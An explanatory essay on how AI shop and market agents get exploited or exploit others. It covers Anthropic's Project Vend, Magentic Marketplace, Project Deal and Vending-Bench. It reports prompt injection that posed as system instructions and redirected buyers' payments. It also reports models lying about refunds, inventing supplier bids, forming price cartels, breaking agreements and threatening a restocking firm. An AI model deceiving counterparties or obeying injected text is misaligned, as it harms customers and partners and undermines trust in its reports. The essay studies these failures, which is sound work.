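Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for real customers in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers through the office messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the fridge. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, but it lost money.

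Claudius's customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, talked it into issuing numerous discount codes. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly everyone qualified for it, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances.

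Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. This reasonably explains the discounts, but not all the losses. Claudius also priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't looked up what they cost. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent that was simply too eager to please would surely have ordered the drinks.

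For the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic ran Claudius on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius customer records, better web search and a display of what each item had cost, and instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare, according to Anthropic's second report on the project (2025). The company thinks the price and delivery checks were among the most useful changes.

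Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Customers had grown tired of asking for discounts, which may explain part of the fall. Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it rejected them. The two agents used the same underlying model, so it isn't surprising that Seymour shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

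Customers then found other ways to take advantage of the shop. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed this and, after more confusion, announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January. Such contracts have been illegal in the United States since 1958, and the agents dropped the idea only after another employee told them about the law.

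Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to outwit the system. *Will AI Replace Traditional Vending* (2025), quoting a report by Futurism, says the shop offered everything for free, ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and went bankrupt.

Anthropic still suspected that helpfulness training caused many of the problems, but it never tested this. It had no comparison model with less of that training, and it changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period. It also didn't train either model specifically to run a shop, and it didn't add new defences against manipulation. Piche and colleagues changed an agent's reward and partner, and O'Neill and colleagues changed an agent's instructions, so their experiments can provide better evidence about cause and effect. But their games are much simpler than a shop, where customers can keep inventing new tricks.

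### Honest and dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated market, which allows honest and dishonest sellers to be compared directly. Agents bought restaurant meals and contractors' services for imaginary customers from businesses represented by other agents. Each buyer had to find a business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

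The researchers wrote an honest description of a business and five manipulative versions. One claimed false awards, another included invented reviews, and a third warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The other two contained text disguised as system instructions to the buyer's agent, a technique called prompt injection. The stronger of these also claimed that competitors were under criminal investigation.

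Resistance to manipulation varied widely between models, even though none had been trained for this particular market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 also resisted well, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

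But every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Buyers did so 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Even Sonnet 4.5, the best at ignoring false claims, chose the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller could exploit this without lying, by replying before other sellers.

The total benefit to customers also fell when the market showed buyers 100 search results instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses led to more poor offers early on, which the agents then accepted.

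These models are now about a year old or more, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found that AI shoppers strongly favoured whichever option came first. It also measured how much more a seller could charge by using a particular marketing message. The AI shoppers responded to some messages and not others, in a pattern that only partly matched human behaviour.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals without anyone stepping in. In parallel versions of the market, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented others. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12, but the people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice.

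In the employees' market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its sales or prices, although similar instructions had helped in the conquest game. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the market was friendly and one person could gain without another losing. Anthropic also says it didn't make the market especially competitive, so the study can't show how the agents would cope with determined cheats.

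### When the agent does the manipulating

More recent models have shown the opposite problem. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending business for a year. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, several earlier Claude models lied about paying refunds, formed price cartels or used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, fixed prices less often and avoided the other tactics, and it also did worse at running the business.

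Anthropic separately found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than its predecessor in several settings where it acted as an agent, including against prompt injection. Additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. One comparison between two models that differed in many ways can't establish that a more honest model is easier to fool.

The deception returned in June, when Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average final balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break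 deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, competing in the same test, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

These models were able to pursue their own interests. An agent rewarded only for profit may learn to cheat honest partners as well as resist dishonest ones, so developers who want to make an agent harder to exploit have to be careful about what they reward.

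### The cost of suspicion

An agent trained against cheats might also come to distrust everybody. The prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much it could lose by doing so. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, a player who always defects earns 10 points, one more than tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the constant defector earns 14 points, 16 fewer than another tit-for-tat player. If every partner is one of these two types, starting with trust is better when more than one in 17 plays tit-for-tat.

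That figure depends on playing ten rounds. With only one round, defecting always earns more, and many customers visit a shop only once. Tit-for-tat also does poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake in the third round, they will take turns defecting until the game ends, and each will earn 26 points instead of 30.

The Trust-and-Split results give some evidence of this drawback in trained agents. Two agents trained to maximize their combined points earned 99.8 points between them, but one of these cooperators and an Advantage Alignment agent together earned only 82.0. The Advantage Alignment agent also took the larger share, though this may be because two of the training runs failed. If the agents from those two runs behaved exactly like selfish agents, the other six would have averaged about 43 points and their partners about 44. Those six would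 then have treated cooperators fairly, but each pair would still have earned about 13% less on average than two cooperators. Some of this shortfall could be due to clumsy play rather than distrust.

Refusing to deal with anyone also hurts an agent. In the conquest game, an agent that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3% of its games, little more than half the usual rate. Manipulators can also exploit an agent's suspicion. In Magentic Marketplace, the false warnings about food poisoning were meant to turn buyers against honest restaurants.

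An agent can be too trusting of some people and too suspicious of others. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also imagined a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find another company to restock the shop. Making it more suspicious in general might have reduced the discounts, but it could also have made the dispute with the employee worse.

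Some protections don't require an agent to judge who is honest. In the second phase, Claudius could send customers a payment link and collect the money before ordering an item. This reduced the risk from customers who never meant to pay, and the others only had to pay a little earlier. Checking an item's cost before quoting a price works similarly. Neither measure would have exposed the false vote for chief executive, because Claudius had no similar check for claims about other people's decisions.
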